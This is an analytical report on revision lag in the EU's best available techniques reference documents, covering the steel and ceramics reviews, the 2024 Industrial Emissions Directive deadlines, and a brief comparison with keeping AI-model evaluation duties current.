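# Revision Lag in the EU's Best Available Techniques Documents, the 2024 Industrial Emissions Reforms and the Pace of AI Evaluation

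## What BAT reference documents are and how they bind factories

The European Union controls pollution from large industrial plants by requiring each one to have a permit from a national or local authority. The limits in the permit come from a technical document that experts have drawn up for the whole sector, called a BAT reference document, or BREF, where BAT stands for best available techniques. There are separate BREFs for refineries, tanneries, paper mills, glassworks and slaughterhouses, among others.

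On 8 March 2012, the EU's Official Journal published the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 28 February 2012* (2012), which sets out conclusions on the emission levels that steelworks can reach with good techniques. The Commission began reviewing those conclusions on 6 March 2026, almost fourteen years later, according to *BREF News* (EU-BRITE, 2026), the news page of the Commission bureau in Seville that runs the reviews. By August, the bureau was still running a survey ahead of the expert group's first meeting, according to the environmental federation EEB (2026). The 2012 conclusions remain the legal reference for every steelworks in the EU until the review ends in a new decision.

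### The four terms

The law behind BAT reference documents is the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED). A directive binds the member states, which must then write it into their own law. The EU amended the IED substantially in 2024.

Best available techniques (BAT) are the most effective ways of preventing or reducing pollution that an industrial sector can apply under economically and technically viable conditions. Article 3(10) of the Industrial Emissions Directive defines each of the three words. "Techniques" covers equipment and also how a plant is designed, built, maintained, run and dismantled. "Available" means that the technique has been developed at a scale the sector can use, taking costs and advantages into account. It doesn't have to be used or made in the EU, as long as the operator can reasonably obtain it. "Best" means most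 effective at protecting the environment as a whole, which since 2024 has expressly included human health and the climate. A process that works only in a laboratory is therefore not BAT, and neither is one that would bankrupt an ordinary operator, but a filter in routine use only in Japan could be.

A BAT reference document (BREF) is the EU document that describes one sector's techniques, their measured performance and the conclusions drawn from them. It is produced through the Seville process, in which the European Commission, member states, industry and NGOs exchange information. The Commission's guidance for that process, *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012), states that a BREF describes techniques and does not prescribe any.

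The BAT conclusions are the part of the BREF that the Commission adopts as a decision, and permits must be based on them. They can be published separately from the rest. For steel, the conclusions came out in March 2012 and, according to EU-BRITE's *Iron and Steel Production*, the full document followed in January 2013.

The BAT-associated emission level, or BAT-AEL, is the range of emissions, from strictest to laxest, that plants reach in normal operation when they apply BAT. Start-ups, shutdowns, leaks and breakdowns don't count as normal operation. An example from the steel conclusions makes this easier to see. A sinter plant bakes fine iron ore into lumps that a blast furnace can take, and its waste gas carries a lot of dust. The European Commission gives two ranges for that dust, both as daily averages per cubic metre of dry gas at standard temperature and pressure:

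- below 1 to 15 milligrams with a bag filter, which strains the gas through fabric;
- below 20 to 40 milligrams with an advanced electrostatic precipitator, which pulls the dust out with an electric field. Existing plants may use this where a bag filter is not applicable, for instance for lack of space.

Two old steelworks can therefore both apply BAT while one emits 5 milligrams and the other 35. The Commission uses ranges because plants differ in size, design and product, and the same technique works better in some than in others.

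### From the document to the chimney

A figure in a technical document becomes a limit on a particular chimney in six steps.

1. A technical working group, made up of experts from all sides, draws up or reviews the BREF, which takes years.
2. A standing forum of member states, industry and NGOs gives its opinion on the proposed content. For steel it did so on 13 September 2011.
3. The Commission puts the BAT conclusions to a committee of member states and adopts them as an implementing decision.
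4. The authority that issues a plant's permit uses the conclusions as the reference for the permit's conditions (Article 14(3) of the IED).
5. It sets emission limit values such that, in normal operation, the plant's emissions do not exceed the BAT-AELs (Article 15(3)). The limit applies at the point where the emissions leave the plant, and the operator gains nothing by diluting them first (Article 15(1)).
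6. The operator measures its emissions and reports the results to the authority at least once a year.

BAT conclusions bind factories through numerical emission limits. Article 15(2) of the Industrial Emissions Directive forbids authorities to prescribe a particular technology when they set these limits, so the owner of a sinter plant may meet its dust limit with any equipment that works. An operator whose chimney emissions exceed the limit is in breach of its permit, whatever filter it has installed.

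An authority may set a limit laxer than the BAT-AELs only if an assessment finds that the costs of meeting them would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit because of the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics. It must give its reasons in an annex to the permit. It is free to set stricter limits than the conclusions require, and it must add further measures where the local air or water would otherwise fail an EU quality standard. Authorities had wide freedom to choose limits within the BAT-AEL range until 2024, when the EU told them to aim for the strictest level that the plant can achieve.

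BREFs were originally guidance. Under the EU's 1996 directive on integrated pollution prevention and control, member states had to take them into account when deciding what BAT was, and *BAT-BREFs*, by the steel industry association EUROFER, still describes their status this way. The Commission proposed a replacement directive in December 2007. The resulting IED came into force on 6 January 2011 and applied to new plants from 7 January 2013, according to Farmer's *Industrial Emissions* (2012). It turned the emission levels in new conclusions into ceilings. For BREFs from before 2011, Article 13(7) makes the conclusions the reference for permits, but their emission levels do not bind as ceilings. The ceramics industry still works under one of these older BREFs, from August 2007.

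### The four-year clock

Article 21(3) of the IED sets the deadline for existing plants to comply. Within four years of the Commission publishing BAT conclusions for a plant's main activity, the authority must reconsider all the permit conditions, update them where necessary, and make sure that the plant meets them. If the authority takes three years to rewrite the permit, an operator that waits for it has one year to order and install a filter.

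For steel, the four-year period ran from March 2012 to March 2016. A new steelworks gets no such period, because its first permit must already be based on the conclusions in force. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which amended the IED, kept four years as the general rule and added longer periods for plants that adopt emerging techniques or are completely rebuilt.

Because Article 21(3) refers to a site's "main activity", old conclusions for that activity can delay the application of newer ones for other processes at the same site. Many steelworks also roll and coat the steel they make, and those processes have their own BREF, with conclusions from November 2022. On the wording of Article 21(3), these newer conclusions do not by themselves start the period for reconsidering the permit of a works whose main activity is making steel. The authority must take them into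 account when it next reconsiders the permit. It can do that at any time, but the paragraph obliges it to do so only when new steel conclusions are published.

### Three ways of being old

People who complain that a BREF is old may mean the age of its data, the time since its adoption, or the delay before plants have to comply. The distinction matters because a reform can shorten one of these without changing the others.

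BAT-AELs come from measurements at working plants, which the experts have to stop collecting partway through a review so that they can debate the results. In its 2012 guidance, the European Commission puts that cut-off at about month eleven of a review that should take 24 to 29 months in the simplest case. Even on schedule, the newest measurements are 13 to 18 months old when the review ends. Adoption takes further time. For steel, almost six months passed between the forum's opinion and publication. The measurements behind the steel conclusions must date from before September 2011, when the forum gave that opinion.

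By revision lag, most people mean the years since a document was adopted. The EU aims to review each BREF every eight years. In September 2026, *BAT reference documents*, EU-BRITE's running table of all the documents, listed 22 sets of BAT conclusions, and by the table's dates 13 of them were more than eight years old. Another eleven documents dated from 2001 to 2009 and had no successor. The oldest, on industrial cooling systems, was from December 2001.

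Article 21(3) gives existing plants four years to comply after new BAT conclusions are published. During that time, a plant may lawfully keep operating under its old permit.

Revision lag is the time from the collection of plant data to the date on which existing plants must meet limits based on those data. It equals the age of the data at publication plus the compliance period. On the Commission's own timetable it is 61 to 66 months, a little over five years, before any allowance for adoption or for a review that overruns. It does not include the years since adoption, which determine how long the limits then stay in place. If the Commission replaces a BREF after exactly eight years, existing plants have four more years to meet the new limits, so the old limits apply until the measurements behind them are about thirteen years old, even when everyone is on time. In the steel case, if the review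 takes the full four years that the EU has allowed since 2024 and a decision follows at once, existing works will have until about 2034. By then the measurements behind their 2012 limits will be more than 22 years old.

### Why age matters when the document sets the limit

A permit authority has to start from the BAT conclusions in force when it sets a factory's emission limits, even if those conclusions are outdated. An operator who stays under the limits is within the law, however much cleaner the newest plants have become.

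In the steel conclusions, for example, the European Commission associates the commonly used techniques for reducing sulphur oxides from sinter plants with levels below 350 to 500 milligrams per cubic metre. It also lists wet desulphurisation and a process that uses regenerated activated carbon, both with a level below 100. It describes each as "not used in Europe at the time of writing", warns of high costs, and treats them as options mainly for places where the air would otherwise fail EU standards (or, for the carbon process, for new plants whose operators want to remove several pollutants at once). This was a judgement about the state of the industry in 2012. If costs have fallen since, or operators have gained experience with either process, the level the Commission expects of an ordinary sinter plant will still not change until there is a new decision.

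The IED has provisions that could make up for this. Authorities must keep themselves informed of developments in BAT, and they may set stricter conditions than the conclusions call for. But they are not required to, and an authority that does must defend the stricter limits against an operator who can point to the conclusions and to competitors across the border. Where no BAT conclusions cover a plant, Article 21(4) obliges the authority to reconsider the permit whenever advances in BAT allow a significant cut in emissions. This duty does not apply to a plant that has conclusions, even very old ones. The authority can wait for the next set before reconsidering its permit, unless serious pollution, a pressing safety problem or a quality standard forces an earlier review.

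There are good reasons for some of the lag. A BAT-AEL is by definition a level that plants have reached in normal operation, so someone must first have built the equipment, run it and measured its emissions. A filter is also large and may not fit on the site, so it is reasonable to give the owner a few years and some assurance that the limit won't change again before the filter has paid for itself. How much harm a five-year lag does depends on what changes in those years, and for dust filters it may do little. The European Union nonetheless justified its 2024 reform partly by an evaluation that found the IED "not dynamic enough" and too weak in its support for new processes.

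Lawmakers in several places now want developers of powerful AI models to evaluate them, that is, to test what a model can do or tends to do, above all for dangerous capabilities. Particular tests written into the statute would soon be out of date, as particular filters would have been in the IED, so lawmakers tie the duty to the best current practice. Somebody then has to establish what that practice is and keep the answer current. This is much harder for AI models than for factories, because a test can go out of date within months. Once the best models get nearly every question right, the test gives almost no information about the limits of their abilities, whereas a dust measurement from 2011 is still true of the filter it came from.

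A process that takes two years to get from its first meeting to its conclusions, and four more to reach existing plants, would plainly be too slow for AI evaluation if copied unchanged. The remaining questions are how much of that time parties who disagree need to settle on a legal reference, how much of it the EU has removed since 2024, and whether any process of this kind could make a duty to evaluate AI models keep up with the science of testing them.

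## Why the documents fell behind: reviews up to 2023

The European Commission planned for a typical BREF review to take a little over two years. The early reviews took five years or more, and most BREFs are now older than the eight years the EU aims for. Reviews are slow partly because hundreds of people have to agree on what thousands of measurements mean. The bureau in Seville could also run only a few reviews at once.

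### The planned timetable

*Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012 laying down rules concerning guidance* (2012) sets out the stages of a review and their planned lengths, and the European Commission left it unchanged until 2026. For a review that needs only one draft, the plan is as follows.

| Stage | Planned months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the working group together and asking for its wishes | 2 | 2 |
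| Preparing and holding the kick-off meeting | 3 | 5 |
| Collecting plant data | 6 | 11 |
| Writing the first draft | 4–6 | 15–17 |
| Comments from the working group | 2–3 | 17–20 |
| Preparing and holding the final meeting | 3–5 | 20–25 |
| Writing the final draft, with a last short round of comments | 4 | 24–29 |
| Forum opinion, committee vote, publication | no time set | |

The bureau first asks the members of the technical working group whether they still want to take part and what their "wishes" are, meaning the information they want the review to consider and the corrections they want in the old text. It merges the wishes into one list and calls a kick-off meeting, where the group agrees on the scope of the review and the data to collect. If the group leaves out measurements of a pollutant at this stage, it will have no data from which to derive an emission level a year later.

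Operators then fill in questionnaires about their plants, and members send in reports and case studies. Everyone in the group can read and comment on this material in a shared online system. After six months, the bureau accepts new information only in exceptional cases, when it would substantially change the conclusions.

The bureau writes a draft that contains proposed BAT conclusions. Members have two months to comment, or three if the period runs over the summer or the year-end holidays. The bureau assesses the comments in a background paper and calls the final meeting, where members try to reach consensus. A member who still disagrees can have a "split view" recorded in the document. A new BREF, or a review that greatly widens the scope, normally needs a second draft and a second round of comments, which add five to ten months.

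The forum receives the final draft at least eight weeks before it meets. By then it has little left to decide, because its listed tasks are mostly to clarify wording and to check that the text reports the split views accurately. After the committee's vote, the Commission adopts the conclusions and has them translated into all the EU's official languages for publication. The plan sets no time for these steps, so a review could be on schedule at month 29 and still be far from having legal effect.

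### How long reviews took

LAI (2011), the body in which Germany's federal and state authorities coordinate their work on air pollution, listed how long nine reviews of existing BREFs had taken or the minimum time they would take. The shortest, for cement and lime and for tanneries, took about five years. Glass took five and a half, and pulp and paper and non-ferrous metals at least six. Some reviews still had no expected end date, so their figures were minimums, and they ended up taking much longer. EU-BRITE's list of documents dates the non-ferrous metals conclusions to June 2016 and those for pig and poultry farms to February 2017.

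All nine reviews had begun before the Commission adopted its timetable in February 2012. The Commission was therefore asking working groups to finish in less than half the time they had been taking.

LAI gave the length of the steel review as "full 5 years". The review would therefore have started in about autumn 2006, five years before the forum's opinion on 13 September 2011. Existing steelworks had until March 2016 to comply, about nine and a half years after that start.

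Reviews that began under the 2012 timetable also ran late. For the surface treatment of metals and plastics, which includes electroplating, EU-BRITE published the kick-off meeting report in June 2022 and the first draft in February 2025. That took 32 months, compared with 10 to 12 in the timetable. For ceramics, the final draft is dated April 2026, 62 months after the kick-off report of February 2021, compared with 19 to 24 months in the timetable. The ceramics conclusions still have to pass the committee before the four-year compliance period can start.

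### Two estimates of the whole lag

The highest published estimate of the revision lag is an average of 12.2 years, from the European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024). The EEB, a federation that takes part in the reviews and campaigns for faster and stricter ones, measured the time between the date of the plant data behind each revised set of BAT conclusions and the date when plants had to apply them. That period includes four years for compliance, so the average gap between the data and the publication of the conclusions is 8.2 years.

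The EEB compiled the dates in its own spreadsheet, and the result depends partly on what it counted as the date of the data. A questionnaire can ask for measurements from several past years, and counting from the first of those years gives a longer average than counting from the last. The figure is therefore best read as an estimate by an interested party, though one with long experience of the process.

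The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/75/EU and final reports on its predecessor legislation* (2017) gives no figure for how long a review takes and describes the process as "an excellent example of Better Regulation in practice". The Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive* (2020) acknowledges "almost a ten year time lag" between the start of a review and when plants must meet the resulting requirements. It also states that the lag limits what these industries contribute to the EU's environmental goals.

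The Commission, which runs the process, had some reason to understate the delay, and the EEB had reason to overstate it. Yet their figures differ by only a little over two years, and both are roughly double the five to six years implied by the 2012 plan. An actual lag of about a decade is therefore fairly well established, though the evidence doesn't support the EEB's precision to a decimal place.

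Ferrous metals processing, the sector that rolls and coats steel, shows what the estimates mean in calendar terms. The Commission published its conclusions in November 2022, so existing plants have until November 2026. The data would then date from the following periods:

- the winter of 2020–21, if the review had kept to the 2012 plan and adoption had taken six months, as it did for steel;
- around the end of 2016, if the Commission's lag of almost ten years applies and the data are as old as the start of the review;
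- about September 2014, on the EEB's average.

These are calculations from averages, not the recorded dates of that review. But by either of the two observed figures, a rolling mill that meets its new limits on the last permitted day is only matching what other mills could do at least ten years earlier.

### The age of the documents

Slow reviews leave old documents in force. The table groups the 34 adopted documents on EU-BRITE's list by date, using the date of the BAT conclusions where there are any.

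| Date | Documents | Age in September 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | 1 | almost 25 years | industrial cooling systems |
| 2006–2009 | 10 | 17 to 20 years | ceramics, polymers, organic fine chemicals |
| 2012–2014 | 7 | 12 to 14 years | steel, glass, cement and lime, refineries |
| November 2015 – August 2018 | 7 | 8 to 11 years | non-ferrous metals, pig and poultry farms, waste treatment |
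| December 2019 – November 2024 | 9 | 2 to 7 years | waste incineration, textiles, foundries |

Twenty-five of the 34 are more than eight years old. The number rises to 26 if we date the conclusions for large combustion plants, mainly power stations, from 2017, when the Commission first issued them. EU-BRITE lists them under December 2021, when the Commission re-adopted them.

Five of the 25 documents cover subjects common to many sectors, such as monitoring, storage, or how to compare costs, and a method for comparing costs probably goes out of date more slowly than a figure for dust emissions. The ten from 2006 to 2009 are a greater concern because several cover whole branches of the chemical industry and none has binding emission levels.

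The eight-year interval was never a firm obligation. It comes from recital 13 of the IED's preamble, under which the Commission "should aim" to update each BREF within that time. The EU first wrote review deadlines into the law in 2024.

### Why reviews took so long

Limited capacity explains much of the delay. In 2017 there were 31 BREFs, so renewing all of them every eight years would have required the bureau to finish almost four reviews a year. According to the European Commission's evaluation, the bureau and the working groups had the resources for six to eight reviews at a time. To keep to the eight-year cycle, each review could last no more than 25 months with eight under way, or 19 months with six. The shortest review in the plan takes 24 months, not counting the work of the forum, the committee and the translators. The eight-year aim was therefore practically out of reach even if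 every review had run on time. Between March 2012 and June 2020 the Commission adopted 17 sets of conclusions, about two a year, which was half the rate needed.

More staff in Seville would have helped only up to a point, because each review also needs experts from national ministries, companies and NGOs. These participants told the Commission that the work already took a great deal of their resources. An environmental group with two or three specialists can't follow a dozen reviews properly.

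The second cause is the volume of material. A review typically draws on 300 to 800 plant questionnaires. In 2017 the European Commission described the review for large combustion plants as the most extensive so far. Its working group of 289 members had 580 questionnaires and 225 reports and case studies to consider, and made 24 site visits. The first draft received 8,510 comments. The 2012 plan gives the bureau three to five months to analyse the comments and prepare the final meeting. To meet that schedule, the bureau would have had to deal with 1,700 to 2,800 comments a month.

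The IED made this worse. Once emission levels became binding ceilings, the working groups concentrated on collecting and assessing the plant data used to set them. Companies also had much more at stake. If one number in a table may oblige an operator to buy a new filter, its trade association has good reason to dispute that number and send in more data to do so.

Operators choose which data to send, and the European Commission noted in its evaluation that industry had no duty to provide any. Emission measurements were usually plentiful for pollutants that permits already covered, because plants had to monitor them. Data on costs, energy, materials and waste were much scarcer, and companies often supplied them only on condition of confidentiality. For newly recognised pollutants, such as microplastics in waste water, there were often hardly any measurements.

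Confidentiality claims cause trouble because the group has to compare plants, and a low energy figure means little unless the group knows what the plant makes and how much. In 2017 the Commission said that data directly linked to emissions must be open, because the public interest in them overrides commercial secrecy, but that it might have to aggregate or anonymise other information. The European Environmental Bureau objects that the law has never defined confidential business information. It wants a short list of what can count as confidential, and wants all information on environmental performance kept off that list.

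The search for consensus also takes time. When members disagree about an emission level, the bureau has to work through the objections, and the guidance allows an additional full meeting if deciding what counts as BAT is particularly controversial. The EEB argues that working groups also repeat each other's debates, because each sector's group discusses the same filters and standard paragraphs from scratch. It proposes describing common techniques once, in a shared document with default emission levels, and requiring any sector that wants a laxer level to prove that it has a technical reason. Its example is a maximum of 5 milligrams of dust per cubic metre for all sectors, whereas the range for a sinter plant with a bag filter goes up to 15.

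The federation points to the United States as an example of a faster way to set limits. The Environmental Protection Agency starts from a formula: in a category with more than 30 existing sources, the limit may not be laxer than the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. In a sector with 50 plants, this means the average of the best six. The data generally come from chimney tests of three one-hour runs. This requires much less information than several hundred questionnaires and leaves less to negotiate. But three hours of measurements can't show how emissions vary over a year with different fuels, raw materials and loads, so a company could reasonably object to a permanent limit based on them. The EU avoids this objection by using longer data series, which take more time to collect.

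### "Not dynamic enough"

In 2024, the EU summarized the evaluation's findings as "not dynamic enough". The European Commission's staff had been more cautious in 2020, concluding that the directive could respond to new environmental problems but was held back by the length of the reviews, the time between them and the need for monitoring data. They also called BAT inherently "backward looking", since it covers only techniques already in commercial use.

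This second point would hold even if reviews were quick. In the evaluation, the Commission's staff argued that the system still rewards innovation indirectly. If an operator chooses to install something better than its permit requires, the next review can take the technique into account, and the whole sector may then have to match it. That is a plausible incentive for a company that sells the technique or wants its competitors to face the same costs, but its value depends on when the next review takes place. A steelmaker that installed a cleaner process in 2013 would have had to wait until 2026 for a review to begin.

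Among people who worked with the system, just over half of the respondents in most groups told the Commission that the process was about the right length. Of the rest, member states and the group that included environmental NGOs tended to find it too long, while companies tended to find it too short.

### The case for a slow process

Companies that want more time may simply want to put off new costs, but a better argument for longer reviews is that they can make emission levels easier to defend. These levels bind tens of thousands of plants in countries with very different industries, and authorities have to answer operators who say that they can't be met. That objection is harder to sustain when the levels are based on hundreds of real plants and industry experts have helped to write them.

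Some evidence supports this. By the time of the 2020 evaluation, the committee of member states had never voted down a set of BAT conclusions, and support sometimes reached 100%. Authorities had granted exemptions to 82 of about 780 iron, steel and glass plants, or just over 10%, so most plants could apparently meet the limits. The European Commission estimated that the steel conclusions bring health and environmental benefits of €932 million a year, against €90 million a year in investment costs. The careful review behind them had a one-time administrative cost of about €7.9 million, which is very small by comparison, and 27 countries would spend far more if each did the work alone.

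However, plants also accept limits easily when the limits require little change. The same study of the steel conclusions found that they had affected only about 20% of the processes in the sector, though this figure is uncertain because most of the steel industry declined to cooperate. The Commission's staff suspected that the conclusions were lenient because the working group had done most of its work under a less rigorous method, before the 2012 guidance existed. If they were right, stricter conclusions needed a more rigorous method and more data, which is an argument for the slow process. The working group for large combustion plants had far more data, and the staff expected its conclusions to reduce emissions at about 72% of the biggest plants that burn solid fuels.

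A consensus on a lenient range also carries less weight if the regulated industry is over-represented in the group that reached it. The European Environmental Bureau complains that this is true of the working groups, and that some governments have let people with ties to the regulated companies speak for them. In November 2018 the Commission insisted that public servants lead the national delegations. According to the Bureau, six countries still had industry representatives in their delegations to the ceramics review.

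Poland, which relied heavily on coal, challenged the 2017 conclusions for large combustion plants in court. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the decision adopting them because the Commission had applied the wrong voting rules in the committee. The court did not rule on the emission levels, and it kept the limits in force while the Commission held a new vote. The Commission adopted the conclusions again before the end of the year.

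## The deadlines of 2024 and the first reviews run under them

In 2022, the European Commission proposed amending the IED, two years after its staff had put the time from the start of a review to compliance at almost ten years. The amended directive of 2024 set the first time limits for reviews. Since then, seven reviews have been under way in Seville, and two have reached their final meeting.

### What business and environmental groups asked for

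In *Revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive*, BusinessEurope, the confederation of Europe's national business federations, asked lawmakers to keep the Seville process and limit changes to "the absolute minimum". It agreed that the process was long and complex, and therefore urged caution about adding new sectors. The only time limit it wanted was a fixed period for national authorities to deliver revised permits.

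A faster permit would leave the operator more of the four compliance years to build, but the data behind the limits would be just as old.

The European Environmental Bureau wanted to change the reviews themselves. Besides the US 12% formula and a shared document of common techniques, its proposals of February 2024 contained three more ideas:

- Working groups would take data only from plants that already meet the existing conclusions, possibly with a margin of 15–25% on top, which politicians would set.
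- The Commission could review part of a BREF, for instance one pollutant that does serious harm or one process where technology has advanced quickly.
- If the Commission had not published a revised BREF by August 2028, a tightened version of the old conclusions would apply automatically.

The automatic tightening is the most interesting of these because it changes who gains from delay. At the moment, an operator who expects stricter limits benefits from every extra month of review. If the politicians chose a factor of 20%, the upper limit for dust from a sinter plant with a bag filter would fall from 15 to 12 milligrams per cubic metre in August 2028, whether or not the working group had finished.

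The size of the factor is crucial, as the federation acknowledges. If the steel industry expected a review to arrive at 5 milligrams, it would still prefer 12 and could go on stalling. There is also an objection in principle that a BAT-AEL is a level plants have reached, while a percentage cut is a political choice with no measurements behind it. This objection is weak for sinter dust, since the existing range starts below 1 milligram, so some plants must already emit less than 12. It is stronger for a pollutant with a narrow range, where a 20% cut could set a limit below anything a plant has achieved.

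In amending Article 13, which governs reviews, lawmakers set deadlines but included neither the automatic tightening nor a rule about which plants may supply data.

### What Article 13 now requires

The European Union brought the amended directive into force on 4 August 2024. These are its time limits for the different steps.

| Step | Time limit | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing each BREF again | eight years | "shall aim at" |
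| Exchange of information for one BREF | four years | "shall not exceed" |
| Forum's opinion | six months after the working group's final meeting | "shall be submitted within" |
| Committee vote and adoption by the Commission | none | |
| Publishing the adopted documents | no fixed period | "without undue delay" |

Moving the eight-year cycle from the preamble into an article gives it more weight, but the Commission only has to aim to meet it, so it is not in breach merely because a BREF is more than eight years old. The Commission must also give priority to the documents with the most potential to protect health or the environment, which gives it a legal reason to delay revising some of the others.

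The four-year limit is binding, but Article 13 weakens it by not defining when the exchange of information starts or ends. The four years could start when the bureau calls the working group together or at the kick-off meeting, which may be many months later. They could end at the final meeting or when the forum gives its opinion.

The bureau's four months to finish the draft and the forum's eight weeks to read it take up almost all of the six months allowed for the forum's opinion.

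Article 13 specifies no consequence for a missed deadline. If a review takes more than four years, the old conclusions remain the reference for permits and the working group continues its review. A member state could in principle ask the EU courts to find that the Commission had failed to act, but the judgment would not set any emission levels.

Four years is ambitious compared with how long reviews had taken. But it is at least nine months longer than the Commission's 2012 plan allows, even for a review with a second draft.

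Even if every review met the four-year deadline, the documents would not be revised on an eight-year cycle unless many more reviews ran at the same time. EU-BRITE lists 34 adopted documents. If each review took the full four years, 17 would have to be under review at any time, more than twice as many as the bureau and the working groups could manage in 2020. With eight under review at a time, two reviews would finish each year, no more than before the reform, and reviewing all 34 would take 17 years.

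The seven reviews now under way include three for sectors that have never had a BREF: ore mining, landfills and battery factories. These three will add new documents but update none of the existing ones. Under the preamble, the Commission should "commit adequate resources" to the forum and the working groups, but this is not binding.

The EU did try to deal with one cause of delay, disputes over confidential data. Companies may now give such data to the Commission, which may normally share them only with public officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else in the working group receives anonymised figures. If anonymising would make the exchange of information useless, representatives of industry associations and NGOs may also see the originals after signing. Companies therefore have less reason to withhold figures on energy and costs. But a member who disputes an emission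 level may have to do so without knowing which plant a figure came from.

For existing plants, a slow review now delays most of the 2024 reform as well as new emission levels. According to the preamble, these plants may follow the directive as it stood on 3 August 2024 until new BAT conclusions appear or the authority updates their permit. The EU set a final deadline of twelve years for existing activities and ten for new ones, citing the number of BREFs awaiting review. Twelve years covers one eight-year review cycle plus four years to comply.

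### The new guidance

Article 13 also required the Commission to amend its 2012 guidance on reviews by 1 July 2026, but the Commission missed that date. The committee of member states approved the draft on 13 July (EU-BRITE, 2026), and the Commission still had to adopt and publish it.

By late November there was no sign that the Commission had adopted the decision. On 17 November, Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, still listed it as a draft. The bureau's news page, where EU-BRITE had announced the committee's vote, had not reported the decision's adoption by 22 November. The committee had approved the rules for large pig and poultry farms on the same day as the decision, and the Commission adopted those rules on 8 October, according to Eunews' *Pigs and poultry* (2026).

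A Norwegian ministry's summary of the draft, which Europalov reproduces, lists these changes to the process:

- The Commission may review part of a BREF.
- It must update each BREF within eight years of adopting the last version, and a review may take no more than four years.
- The stages of a review change.
- The EU's chemicals and environment agencies take part, as does the innovation centre INCITE.
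- Stronger rules protect confidential information.

The ministry states the eight-year interval more firmly than the directive, which only requires the Commission to aim for it. The directive ranks above the guidance, whatever the final wording.

The draft includes only one of the European Environmental Bureau's proposals, partial reviews, which could save a lot of time. Under the new guidance, a working group for steel could, for example, review only sulphur oxides, with a short questionnaire for the operators of sinter plants, and leave coke ovens and electric furnaces for later. Operators may well object, because each new set of conclusions for their main activity would presumably start another four-year period for reconsidering the permit, and a plant could end up rebuilding its gas cleaning in stages.

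The draft also requires working groups to look beyond emissions and consider resource efficiency, waste, the circular economy, hazardous chemicals, greenhouse gases, biodiversity and critical raw materials. They must also derive performance levels, some of them binding, for things like water and energy use. In the old reviews, working groups found data on energy, materials and waste the hardest to get. BusinessEurope had warned against adding more to a process that was already long, and early evidence from the ceramics review supports that warning.

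### The reviews caught halfway

EU-BRITE's list gives the date of the kick-off report for five of the reviews, and its news page gives the date of the batteries meeting. The next table counts four years from each date. It omits steel because the steel working group had not yet held a kick-off meeting.

| Review | Kick-off | Four years end | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | February 2021 | February 2025 | final meeting February 2026 |
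| Surface treatment of metals and plastics | June 2022 | June 2026 | final meeting ended 2 October 2026 |
| Large-volume inorganic chemicals | January 2023 | January 2027 | no first draft |
| Mining of ores | March 2025 | March 2029 | no first draft |
| Landfills | October 2025 | October 2029 | no first draft |
| Batteries | June 2026 | June 2030 | no first draft |

The ceramics review took five years from the kick-off report to the final meeting, a year more than the new limit. The reform itself probably caused part of the overrun. The group had been at work for almost three and a half years when the amended directive came into force, and its draft conclusions followed the old law, so it in effect went through the drafting stage again. Industry associations were already discussing an informal July 2024 version of the new conclusions in the IE Alliance's *Joint Statement on Decarbonisation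 & Best Available Techniques Reference documents* (2024). In January 2025, EU-BRITE (2025) issued an "updated first draft" with the first proposed conclusions under the amended directive, and members had until the end of February to comment.

*Navigating the Ceramics Best Available Technique Reference Document Revision*, an article in the brick and tile trade journal zi-online, reported that the ceramics industry expected a final meeting by December 2025 and publication in the first half of 2026. More than 130 experts met from 2 to 6 February 2026 (EU-BRITE, 2026). The bureau had the final draft ready in April, in about half the time the 2012 guidance allows.

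The forum's opinion was due by 6 August. On 25 August, EU-BRITE's *Ceramic Manufacturing Industry* still gave the status as "Review started" and listed nothing newer than the April draft. The forum may have met its deadline without that page being updated, but publication had certainly not happened in the first half of the year.

Smitheries and foundries are the most recent case with known dates for the last steps. The forum gave its opinion on 29 and 30 April 2024 (EU-BRITE, 2024), and the conclusions appeared in the Official Journal on 6 December (EU-BRITE, 2024). The committee stage, adoption, translation and publication therefore took a little over seven months. If the ceramics forum met its August deadline and the remaining steps take as long, the conclusions will come out in about March 2027. Existing brickworks and tile factories would then have until March 2031, ten years after the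 kick-off report, which almost exactly matches the Commission's old estimate of the delay.

The review for the surface treatment of metals and plastics did somewhat better, taking 51 months from the kick-off report to the final meeting, three over the limit. Most of the overrun against the 2012 timetable came after the data had been collected. The timetable allows five to eight months from the first draft to the final meeting, but this group took 19, including a second workshop in March 2026 to go through the data on emissions, energy and water. The forum has until 2 April 2027 to give its opinion.

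The inorganic chemicals review will almost certainly miss the limit if the limit runs from kick-off. In July 2026 the EEB noted that nobody had yet proposed conclusions for the sector, and the bureau's list still showed no draft in September. The ceramics review took 13 months from its updated draft to its final meeting. Even if the chemicals draft had appeared the day after the September list, the same pace would put the final meeting in October 2027, 57 months after kick-off.

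Whether the EU's four-year limit covers these three reviews is unsettled. Article 13 makes no exception for work already under way in August 2024. On a literal reading, the ceramics group had only six months left when the limit came into force, too little time to expect it to finish. A more lenient reading would count the four years for old reviews from 4 August 2024. Ceramics would then have used 18 months and metal surface treatment 26, and inorganic chemicals would have until August 2028. The Commission published questions and answers on the amended directive on 15 September 2026. The law firm NNDKP (2026) lists emission limits, surface water, performance levels and management systems among the topics they cover, but does not mention the duration of reviews.

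These three reviews are therefore a poor test of the new deadline, though they do show how fast the bureau and its groups were working when it was introduced. The groups for mining, landfills and batteries began after August 2024, so the limit covers them on any reading, but it can't expire for any of them before 2029. They also have no earlier BREF to revise, and the 2012 guidance assumes a second draft for new documents.

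### Steel, from 2026 to about 2035

The steel BREF is the first existing BREF whose review began under the new deadlines. EU-BRITE (2026) called the working group together on 6 March 2026. It labels the review's online folder "2026-2030", which suggests that the bureau counts the four years from that call rather than from the kick-off meeting.

The bureau is trying to do more of the work before the kick-off meeting. Its survey, open until 10 July, covered 18 subjects and included proposals on most of them, with which members could agree, partly agree or disagree. The proposals drew on the EU's emissions database, a screening of existing permits and a report on new techniques. The bureau wants the kick-off meeting to settle most of the issues on which the group will collect data. It also proposed collecting no confidential information, which would avoid the disputes over secrecy but could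 leave gaps in the figures on costs and energy.
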